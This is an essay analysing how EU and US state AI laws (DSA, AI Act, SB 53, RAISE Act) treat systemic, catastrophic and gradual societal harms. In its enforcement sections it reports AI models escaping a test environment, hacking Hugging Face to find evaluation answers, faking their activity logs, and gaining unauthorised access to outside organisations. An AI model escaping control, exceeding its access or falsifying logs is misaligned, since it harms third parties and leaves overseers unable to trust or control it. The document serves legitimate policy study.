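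This is a good answer to the charge that the Act orders censorship, but a less convincing answer to the concern that it makes platforms too cautious. A platform could show everyone less political content of every kind. Few users would notice, and the company would have less to explain in its next report. The Commission could reduce this danger by publishing examples of measures that go too far. It has not concluded any civic discourse case, which has avoided the worst abuse of a vague term but left companies to guess what the term means.

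### Companies that define their own risks

The legal scholar Rachel Griffin criticises the Act for letting companies define the risks they must manage. What counts as harm to public debate is a political question, and a company has an interest in answering it in a way that does not require it to change its business. X's report, for example, places most of the risk of fake sexual images outside its own service. The reports also do not establish whether users are safe.

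The case for self-assessment is that a company knows its service better than any regulator does, and that others check its work. For two years in a row, the auditor FTI Consulting has rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors, rejecting its reasons for not verifying ages across the site. The fines against Temu and AliExpress also show that the Commission will overrule a company that underestimates a risk.

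These checks can be slow. Meta identified the risk of scam advertisements, but the Commission found the risk largely unchanged over the company's first four annual reports. Pornhub has still not introduced the age checks.

Mandates built around identifiable harms also work best when outsiders can collect their own evidence. Anyone can buy a charger from Temu and test it, but nobody outside TikTok can see what millions of voters watched in the week before an election unless TikTok supplies the data. Researchers' access to platform data therefore matters more for assessing risks to civic discourse than for finding unsafe products. The first fine under the Act was partly for failing to provide such access, which makes it more useful against diffuse harms than its subject suggests.

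### The delegation example

If the country in the delegation example copied the Act, it would first have to change the threshold, which counts users. A supplier's model might decide a million loan applications a year while only a few thousand bank employees use it, and the baker who is refused a loan is not a user. The legislature would do better to count the people a supplier's systems make decisions about, which would probably bring all five suppliers under the law.

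Each supplier would then have to start looking for foreseeable harm in the first year, when there are only 101,200 hand-overs and the staff still know how to do the work. It would also need a new assessment before launching a feature that let its systems act without waiting for an official's approval. The regulator could demand design changes, such as having the system withhold its recommendation in one case out of 20 until the official had recorded a decision. This would keep officials in practice and let the regulator see how well they did.

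The reports might be reassuring. Each supplier would assess its own service, find few mistakes, and correctly point out that voters would regain nothing if it alone withdrew. Someone would therefore have to combine the five reports. The Commission and a board of national regulators already publish a yearly overview of the risks that platforms report, and a similar body could require all five suppliers to count hand-overs and overrulings in the same way.

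The wording on elections would cause more trouble. In this country, campaigns are free, debate is lively and officials count every vote correctly, but people can no longer change anything by winning. A supplier could argue that this loss of power is not an effect on "electoral processes", so the legislature would need to add it explicitly to the list of risks.

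## General-purpose AI with systemic risk under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that make the most capable AI models, which it calls providers, to look for "systemic risks" and reduce them. Unlike the Digital Services Act, which applies to services with very large audiences, it also covers models that the public never uses directly. The definition of systemic risk includes harm to society as a whole, so in principle a provider could have to consider a slow loss of human influence. But the official guidance and enforcement so far have concentrated on four more sudden dangers.

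### The definition, phrase by phrase

The European Commission's *Article 3*, which defines the Act's terms, first describes a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". A general-purpose model can do many tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

The words "specific to" considerably narrow the Act's definition of systemic risk. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, set out three ways to read them. On the strictest reading, a risk counts only if weaker models don't pose it at all, which would exclude almost everything, since older models can also help with a cyberattack. On the loosest, the risk only has to come from something advanced models can do, such as writing text, even if weaker models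 can do it too. They would like a more open definition, but conclude that the Act best fits a middle reading, on which the risk must be significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others.

The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of negative effects, actual or "reasonably foreseeable", on fundamental rights, public health, public security, safety or "the society as a whole". Foreseeable effects are enough, as under the Digital Services Act. The AI Act does not define "the society as a whole", but the phrase comes close to what Smuha calls societal harm.

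Read literally, though, the Act treats damage to society as a systemic risk only if it also affects the market. People could lose political influence while trade and profits grow. Hacker and colleagues favour a broader reading, in which the EU's market includes the rights and legal rules that make it up. The Act's first article supports this reading, because it names democracy and the rule of law among the things the Act protects.

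Finally, the risk must be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model's provider through the companies that build products on it to the people who use them. For example, a biased model can spread its bias to a bank's loan software and an employer's hiring tool. This requirement suits diffuse harm well because it concerns what happens when thousands of firms use the same model.

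The Act defines "risk" as the probability of an occurrence of harm combined with its severity. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that anyone who measures a probability first has to define the event. A provider can estimate the chance that someone will use its model to attack a power grid next year. A gradual loss of influence has no such event, so somebody would have to invent one, such as fewer than half of new housing laws having their intended effect by 2035.

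### Which models count, and what their providers must do

Article 51 classifies a model as having systemic risk in either of two cases. The first is when the model has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would take about 12 days to reach that threshold. A provider can try to rebut the presumption. In the second case, the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists, that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact. An annex lists factors for the Commission to consider, including how many businesses and individuals use the model.

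As in finance and platform law, the provider takes on extra duties without having done anything wrong. The threshold is easy to apply but crude. The experts who led the drafting of the safety guidance assumed that only five to 15 providers would have these duties. In their statement accompanying the final text, included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update the threshold.

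The threshold can also miss dangerous models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that designs proteins and might help someone make a biological weapon. Training it took about a tenth of the compute set by the threshold. The Commission could still designate it for its capabilities, but only if it counted as general-purpose, and the Commission's guidelines use the ability to generate language as a criterion for that.

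Article 55 gives providers of classified models four duties:

- to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
- to track and report serious incidents
- to protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack

### Four named risks

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to carry out these duties. It is voluntary, but a provider that does not follow it must show compliance another way. Its safety chapter requires signatories to identify the systemic risks from a model, estimate each one, decide whether it is acceptable and reduce it if it is not. They must do this before putting the model on the market and report the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

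They must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The Code defines "loss of control" as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Gradual disempowerment sounds similar, but it could happen even if every model followed instructions perfectly. Harmful manipulation means the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. Such manipulation could damage democracy, but the definition does not cover a newspaper that lets an honest system choose its front page.

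The first draft, from November 2024, had a longer list. According to DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft*, it also named the automation of AI research and large-scale discrimination. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes that, under manipulation, the draft included loss of trust in the media and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge". Both effects could harm people without anyone trying to deceive them.

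| Risk named in the first draft | Treatment in the final Code |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Always assessed |
| Cyber offence | Always assessed |
| Loss of control | Always assessed |
| Persuasion and manipulation, including loss of trust in media and homogenised knowledge | Always assessed, but defined as strategic distortion |
| Automated AI research | Partly included under loss of control |
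| Large-scale discrimination | An example to consider when looking for other risks |

The third draft of the Code of Practice, in March 2025, moved discrimination and privacy to an optional list of risks. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), objected that the drafters had read the Act too narrowly, as if it required a model's most advanced capabilities to cause the harm. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society organisations added that outside assessors would examine only the risks that providers had chosen, and that providers could withhold information about other risks from companies building on their models.

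The Act does mention discrimination and privacy, as the critics said. But the causal link the drafters used comes from the Act's definition of systemic risk, which includes the words "specific to". A short list was also practical, because a laboratory can more easily test whether a model helps a novice make a weapon than whether it weakens a parliament.

### Whether loss of human influence can enter as another risk

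The final Code no longer leaves wider risks entirely optional. Measure 2.1 requires signatories to list other risks that could be systemic, drawing on an appendix whose examples include economic security, democratic processes and "concentration of power". Signatories then analyse each risk and decide whether it is systemic. The assessment can therefore include a gradual loss of human influence, although the Code does not name it.

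Several parts of the Code would support including it. The appendix treats the number of businesses using a model, the level of human oversight and interactions with other AI systems as possible sources of risk. In the Code's recitals, signatories also accept that they should extrapolate from current adoption rates when looking for risks, especially where the science is incomplete. Kulveit and colleagues extrapolate in roughly this way.

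The Code also lists characteristics that make a risk more likely to be systemic. A gradual loss of influence has some of them, since it grows with the number of users, sets off further losses and is hard to reverse. It lacks others, since it does not arrive rapidly and a small number of actors cannot trigger it alone. But none of these characteristics is essential.

The Act sets the essential tests, and the hardest to pass is that the risk must be "specific to" the capabilities of the most advanced models. A provider could argue that firms hand over more decisions as models improve, so the most advanced models carry the greatest risk. Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, supports this argument. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 110* states that systemic risk increases with both capabilities and reach, and it lists negative effects on democratic processes among the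 examples. But a task such as choosing which homes to inspect may not require an advanced model. If a five-year-old model does it equally well, the risk is not specific to the most advanced models.

The provider makes this decision first, and it has little reason to conclude that its product's success is the problem. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking" elsewhere in the Act, where companies that choose how to measure risk can pick a method that lightens their duties. The same incentive exists here. The AI Office could counter it without changing the Code, because signatories must consider relevant information from the AI Office or its scientific panel. A published analysis of how delegation affects democratic control would make the subject much harder for providers to omit.

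### Serious incidents and manipulative AI

Providers look for systemic risks in advance, but they report harm incident by incident. The Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

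The Code requires the report to include the incident's start and end dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events that led to the harm, and the model involved. These items correspond almost exactly to the three premises of an ordinary mandate. The deadline, counted from when the provider learns of its model's involvement, ranges from two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for incidents such as harm to health or fundamental rights.

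The format suits incidents because other companies need dates and causes to learn from such reports. The wording is also fairly flexible, since an indirect link is enough and the provider may approximate a date. But a provider has nothing to report if its model works properly and everyone uses it lawfully, even if a million people have stopped making decisions for themselves.

The Act's ban on manipulative AI also depends on harm. Article 5 forbids systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm", a threshold similar to the one in the FTC's unfairness test. A parallel ban protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. According to a recital, the harm may accumulate over time, so a chatbot that gradually persuades a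 lonely user to give away her savings could fall under the ban. Someone must still show that the system distorted her decisions and was reasonably likely to cause her significant harm.

In *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Ottawa, Boine (2025) argues that the ban covers too little because EU law relies on mistaken ideas about human rationality and free will. Her criticism is persuasive for companion chatbots, whose influence can be hard to separate from affection. The ban is less likely to cover gradual disempowerment, which does not require manipulation. For example, a manager who accepts a system's advice because it is usually better than his own judgment has made an informed choice.

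### Whether the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better

Hacker and colleagues think the older Digital Services Act handles systemic risk better than the AI Act. It names effects on civic discourse and fundamental rights directly, does not require an impact on the market, and does not limit systemic risk to the most advanced technology. Under the AI Act, a risk could stop being systemic just because a better model came out, even if people kept using the old one in the same way.

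Hacker and colleagues' best example is hallucination, the tendency of AI models to state false things confidently. In one study they cite, GPT-3.5 hallucinated at a rate of 40% and the more advanced GPT-4 at 29%. Hallucination therefore seems to fail the test if the risk has to be greater in the most advanced models. But the newer model could still produce more false answers in total if people used it more. At those rates, a million answers from GPT-3.5 would include 400,000 false ones, while 10 million from GPT-4 would include 2.9 million. The definition mentions reach, so a regulator could reasonably compare the totals. Hacker and colleagues see a different and narrow way to include hallucination, which is that people may believe a better-written falsehood more readily.

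The AI Act does better in their other two tests. They conclude that large-scale discrimination can qualify as a systemic risk under it, and that environmental damage can too, because advanced models use disproportionate amounts of energy and water. This suggests that the definition is awkward but usable by a regulator willing to read it broadly.

The Digital Services Act has a larger weakness when a loss of influence is spread across the economy, because it may never cover a model that thousands of banks and public offices use behind the scenes. The AI Act applies to that model's provider and explicitly considers how risks spread through other companies' products. The Digital Services Act describes the risk better, but the AI Act covers more of the relevant companies. Hacker and colleagues would drop the AI Act's market requirement and its limit to the most advanced models, which would combine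 the two advantages.

They also want joint assessments where a model forms part of a large platform. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a provider that complies with the Digital Services Act is presumed to have fulfilled the AI Act's corresponding duties for such a model, unless a significant risk falls outside the Digital Services Act. ChatGPT is now under both laws, so regulators will have to make sure that an assessment of its effect on the public does not replace an assessment of the same models' effect on banks and ministries.

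### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) lists the Office's new powers to demand information, evaluate and obtain access to models, order providers to change their practices, and impose fines. A fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

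A few days before the EU's enforcement powers took effect, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the responsible unit had 36 people. The Code's lead drafters had recommended 100.

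The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The requests went to more than 30 providers, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Some concerned safety and others copyright and transparency. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about article 55.

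On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told providers to get their models under control. He said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen disclosed more about the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, links the requests to the Hugging Face attack and to a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

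Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, partly because the Act's definition excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market, and the OpenAI models escaped during a test. The scope of the mandate can therefore be uncertain even when an event is dramatic and the responsible company is obvious.

None of the enforcement reported so far concerns a slow effect on society. The closest is Virkkunen's statement that the requests also covered how companies monitor the use of their models. Such monitoring could reveal growing dependence as well as misuse. The AI Office has not announced a fine under these rules. The newest prohibition in Article 5, which took effect on 2 December, covers AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, so it too protects identifiable victims.

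These priorities are reasonable for a unit with roughly one employee for each provider it questioned. An AI agent that hacks another company needs immediate attention. The danger is that gradual effects will never become urgent enough to get the unit's attention, especially if more incidents occur in the next year.

The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a confidential channel for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build on the models. Anyone with reason to suspect a breach of the rules can complain and, unlike a plaintiff in an American federal court, need not show that they were personally injured. A complaint does not oblige the AI Office to open a case, but it could draw attention to a risk that a provider had left out.

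The Code also requires signatories to assign responsibility within their organisations for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking systemic risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives detailed advice on how to do this. A regulator could then find out which executive decided that a societal risk was acceptable.

### The delegation example

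The five AI suppliers in the delegation example would be easy to classify. If they divide the firms equally, each has 10,000 business customers, the number at which a model is presumed under the Act's annex to have a high impact on the market because of its reach. The Commission could consider this even if a supplier's model fell below the computing threshold.

Each supplier would then assess the four named risks and might honestly find little to worry about, because its model refuses to help with weapons or cyberattacks, does not manipulate anyone and shuts down on command. When it looked for other risks, it would find risks to democratic processes and concentration of power among the examples. The supplier could answer that it accounts for only a fifth of the hand-overs, and that many customers could do the same work with an older model. The AI Office would have to give all five suppliers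 the same analysis of the combined effect and ask each to respond.

Even a cooperative supplier could do only part of what is needed. It could design its model to require a human decision in some cases, or restrict how customers use it. But the loss of skill occurs inside 50,400 bodies and firms, and the supplier may not know how often their staff overrule the system or when the last experienced inspector has retired. If the AI Office ordered a recall, those bodies and firms would lose the tool before they had regained the skill to work without it.

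Another part of the Act does apply to users. From 2 December 2027, a bank that uses AI to judge whether people are creditworthy will have to assign competent, trained staff to oversee the system. That would preserve some expertise in lending, though the rule does not cover a newspaper that uses AI to choose its lead story. The bank could comply even if its staff accepted 99.8% of the system's recommendations, as long as they had the training and authority to reject them. It would not have to consider how many decisions the other 50,399 bodies and firms had handed over to AI.

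## Catastrophic risk in California's and New York's frontier AI laws

In 2025, California and New York passed laws on the most powerful AI models. Like the EU's AI Act, they place duties on the companies that train these models, and those duties apply before anyone is harmed. The EU's definition of systemic risk extends to "the society as a whole", but the two state laws deal only with catastrophic risk, the danger that a single incident will kill or injure many people or destroy a great deal of property. A gradual loss of human influence, however large, does not fit that definition.

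### The single-incident definition

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use of one, will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise "from a single incident" in which the model does one of three things:

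- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commits a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The words "single incident" again tie the law to a discrete harmful event. A foreseeable risk is enough, even if no incident has happened, but a developer must be able to imagine the incident as one occurrence, such as the release of a pathogen. The developer is responsible, and a bank that merely uses the model has no duties under the law.

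The causal link is looser. A developer need only "materially contribute" to the harm, so it could not defend itself by arguing that a terrorist caused most of it. But the contribution must be to a single incident under SB 53, not to an accumulated total as under the Clean Air Act. SB 53 also excludes information that people could easily find elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government and falls in share prices.

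The bill's July 2025 draft was broader in one respect. It covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", although it required more than 100 victims, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and sabotages a chemical plant, killing 60 people. SB 53 covers the risk of that. Now suppose a million people each have some say in 100 decisions that affect them, and AI takes over one of each person's decisions every year. After ten years they have lost their say in ten million decisions, and SB 53 covers none of it. Two cases in between help to explain why:

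| Case | Total harm | Catastrophic risk under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| One escaped model kills 60 people in one incident | 60 deaths | Yes |
| Escaped models kill one person each in 60 unrelated incidents | 60 deaths | No |
| An AI-run fraud takes $1,000 from each of 2 million people over a year | $2 billion | Doubtful, but the July draft covered a "scheme" |
| A million people each lose their say in one decision a year for ten years | 10 million decisions | No |

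The 60 separate deaths fall outside the definition only because they are spread out. By contrast, the FTC can add up small losses across many consumers. The lost decisions would not count under either draft, because losing a say is not death, injury or property damage. To cover them, a legislature would have to change the kinds of harm included as well as the wording on incidents.

### Duties and penalties in California

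SB 53 applies to any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Each company must publish basic information about a new model, such as its intended uses. It must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, and it must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

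A critical safety incident is one of the following:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- a loss of control that causes death or injury
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk

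Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it. They must summarise their risk assessments for each new model and regularly report to the state on risks from models they use internally. The law does not set a standard for the framework, so a company that promises little can comply easily.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from these larger companies. For a company just over the revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with a maximum fine of at least 3% under the EU's AI Act.

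The law also forbids developers from retaliating against employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. This protection covers only staff whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed it. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report illegal conduct, but a serious danger may not involve any.

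### New York's version

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. The amendments replaced much of the original text with language from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and its thresholds for computing power and revenue.

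| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Special whistleblower protection | Yes | No |

New York also requires large developers to file a statement identifying their major owners and to pay for the new office. Another clause preserves a developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for a harm. This defence matters little when a single model causes a disaster, but it would be powerful if thousands of companies had contributed.

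Illinois has since enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Why legislators chose a narrow law

SB 53 succeeded a stronger bill, SB 1047, which the same state senator, Scott Wiener, introduced in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to hire outside auditors, keep unreasonably dangerous models off the market and be able to shut their models down. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The penalty for a first offence was up to 10% of the computing cost, or $10 million for a model at that threshold.

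Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on evidence and thought a law aimed only at the largest models might give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used for critical decisions. That objection could have led to a law about how organisations use AI, which would have come closer to addressing gradual disempowerment. SB 53 instead kept the focus on large models and required less of their developers than SB 1047 would have.

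After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published their recommendations in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The report favoured "trust but verify", in which companies disclose how they manage risks and others check their claims. It also advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used this advice to justify the three kinds of conduct in the definition, since each had previously required human expertise.

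The same committee analysis describes systemic risks from widespread reliance on AI, including job losses and single points of failure, and calls the possible implications for democracy "profound". Legislators had therefore been told about these risks when they chose a definition that excludes them. Marginal risk does not fully explain the choice, because search engines never took over large numbers of decisions, as AI could.

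Politics explains more of it. The committee lists changes made "to address opposition concerns", including removing audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Wiener told KQED that he had worked hard with Newsom on a meaningful bill "that he would sign".

### The arguments over a narrow definition

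A narrow definition gives developers duties they can understand, since people know roughly what theft and murder are. It also makes it harder for a company to persuade a court that the law is too vague, which is the fair-notice argument for narrow mandates in general. The burden is also small. As of October 2025, analysts thought only a few models exceeded the computing threshold, and most large developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

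*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends SB 53 as a first step that will produce evidence for later laws. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a co-author, also helped lead Newsom's expert group. The argument is persuasive for cyberattacks and weapons but weaker for diffuse harm, because developers have to collect evidence only about catastrophic risk. After five years, legislators might know a lot about escaped models but still have almost no evidence on how many officials could do their jobs without AI.

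California's yearly review will not correct this by itself. The Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of which models and developers the law covers, but it is not required to do so for the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's new office may recommend changes to any part of the state's law.

Critics also doubt that California can enforce even the narrow version. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

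### The Hugging Face attack

The laws faced their first major test in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from an internal evaluation and hacked Hugging Face to look for the answers. OpenAI had switched off the models' usual safeguards to measure how well they could hack. About 700 AI agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

A state official told legislators on 10 August that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, although it was dramatic, its developer was known and its cause was clear. Nobody had died or been injured, and KQED noted that the law also excludes safety evaluations.

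The exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke deception against the developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking. Since the agents had also faked parts of their activity logs, the state could have argued that their deception was reportable. It would still have had to show that the deception demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. Outsiders cannot easily check because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, though the state will publish anonymised totals from 2027.

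In September Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). On 18 November his office announced the next steps toward mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These changes respond to models that escape control, so they may do little about models that work as intended.

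### Federal proposals to override state laws

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In November 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to block enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). On 11 December, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that hindered a "minimally burdensome national standard" (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the agencies would need help from the courts or Congress.

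Two proposals in 2026 went further. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would pre-empt state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The draft would affect state laws related to AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). In September, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), Senate negotiators were considering a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, again in exchange for overriding state laws.

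One national standard would spare companies from following many different ones, and a power to block models would be stronger than anything in SB 53. But if Congress defined the harm as narrowly as California does and overrode state AI laws of every kind, no state could experiment with a broader definition that included diffuse harm. SB 53, by contrast, overrides only city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so a city could still limit which decisions its own departments hand to AI.

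### The delegation example

If the country in the delegation example copied SB 53, all five AI suppliers would probably exceed its thresholds. Each would publish a framework, test whether its models could help with weapons, and report, perhaps accurately, that the risk of catastrophe was low. There would be 1,012,000 hand-overs by year ten, but the suppliers would have no incidents to report, because nobody had died in one and the housing inspectorate's boiler checks had probably saved lives.

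A supplier could voluntarily add a promise to its framework, such as warning customers when their staff have almost stopped overruling the system. If the supplier broke that promise, the attorney general might be able to penalise it, although the supplier could argue that the law defines a framework as a plan for catastrophic risks. The supplier would therefore be safer not making the promise.

Suppose an analyst at one supplier notices that customers' staff overrule the supplier's system in only 0.2% of cases, down from 8%, and tells the attorney general. The copied law would not stop the supplier from firing her, because she has reported neither a catastrophic risk nor a breach of that law. A general whistleblower law like California's would not help her either, since the supplier has done nothing illegal.
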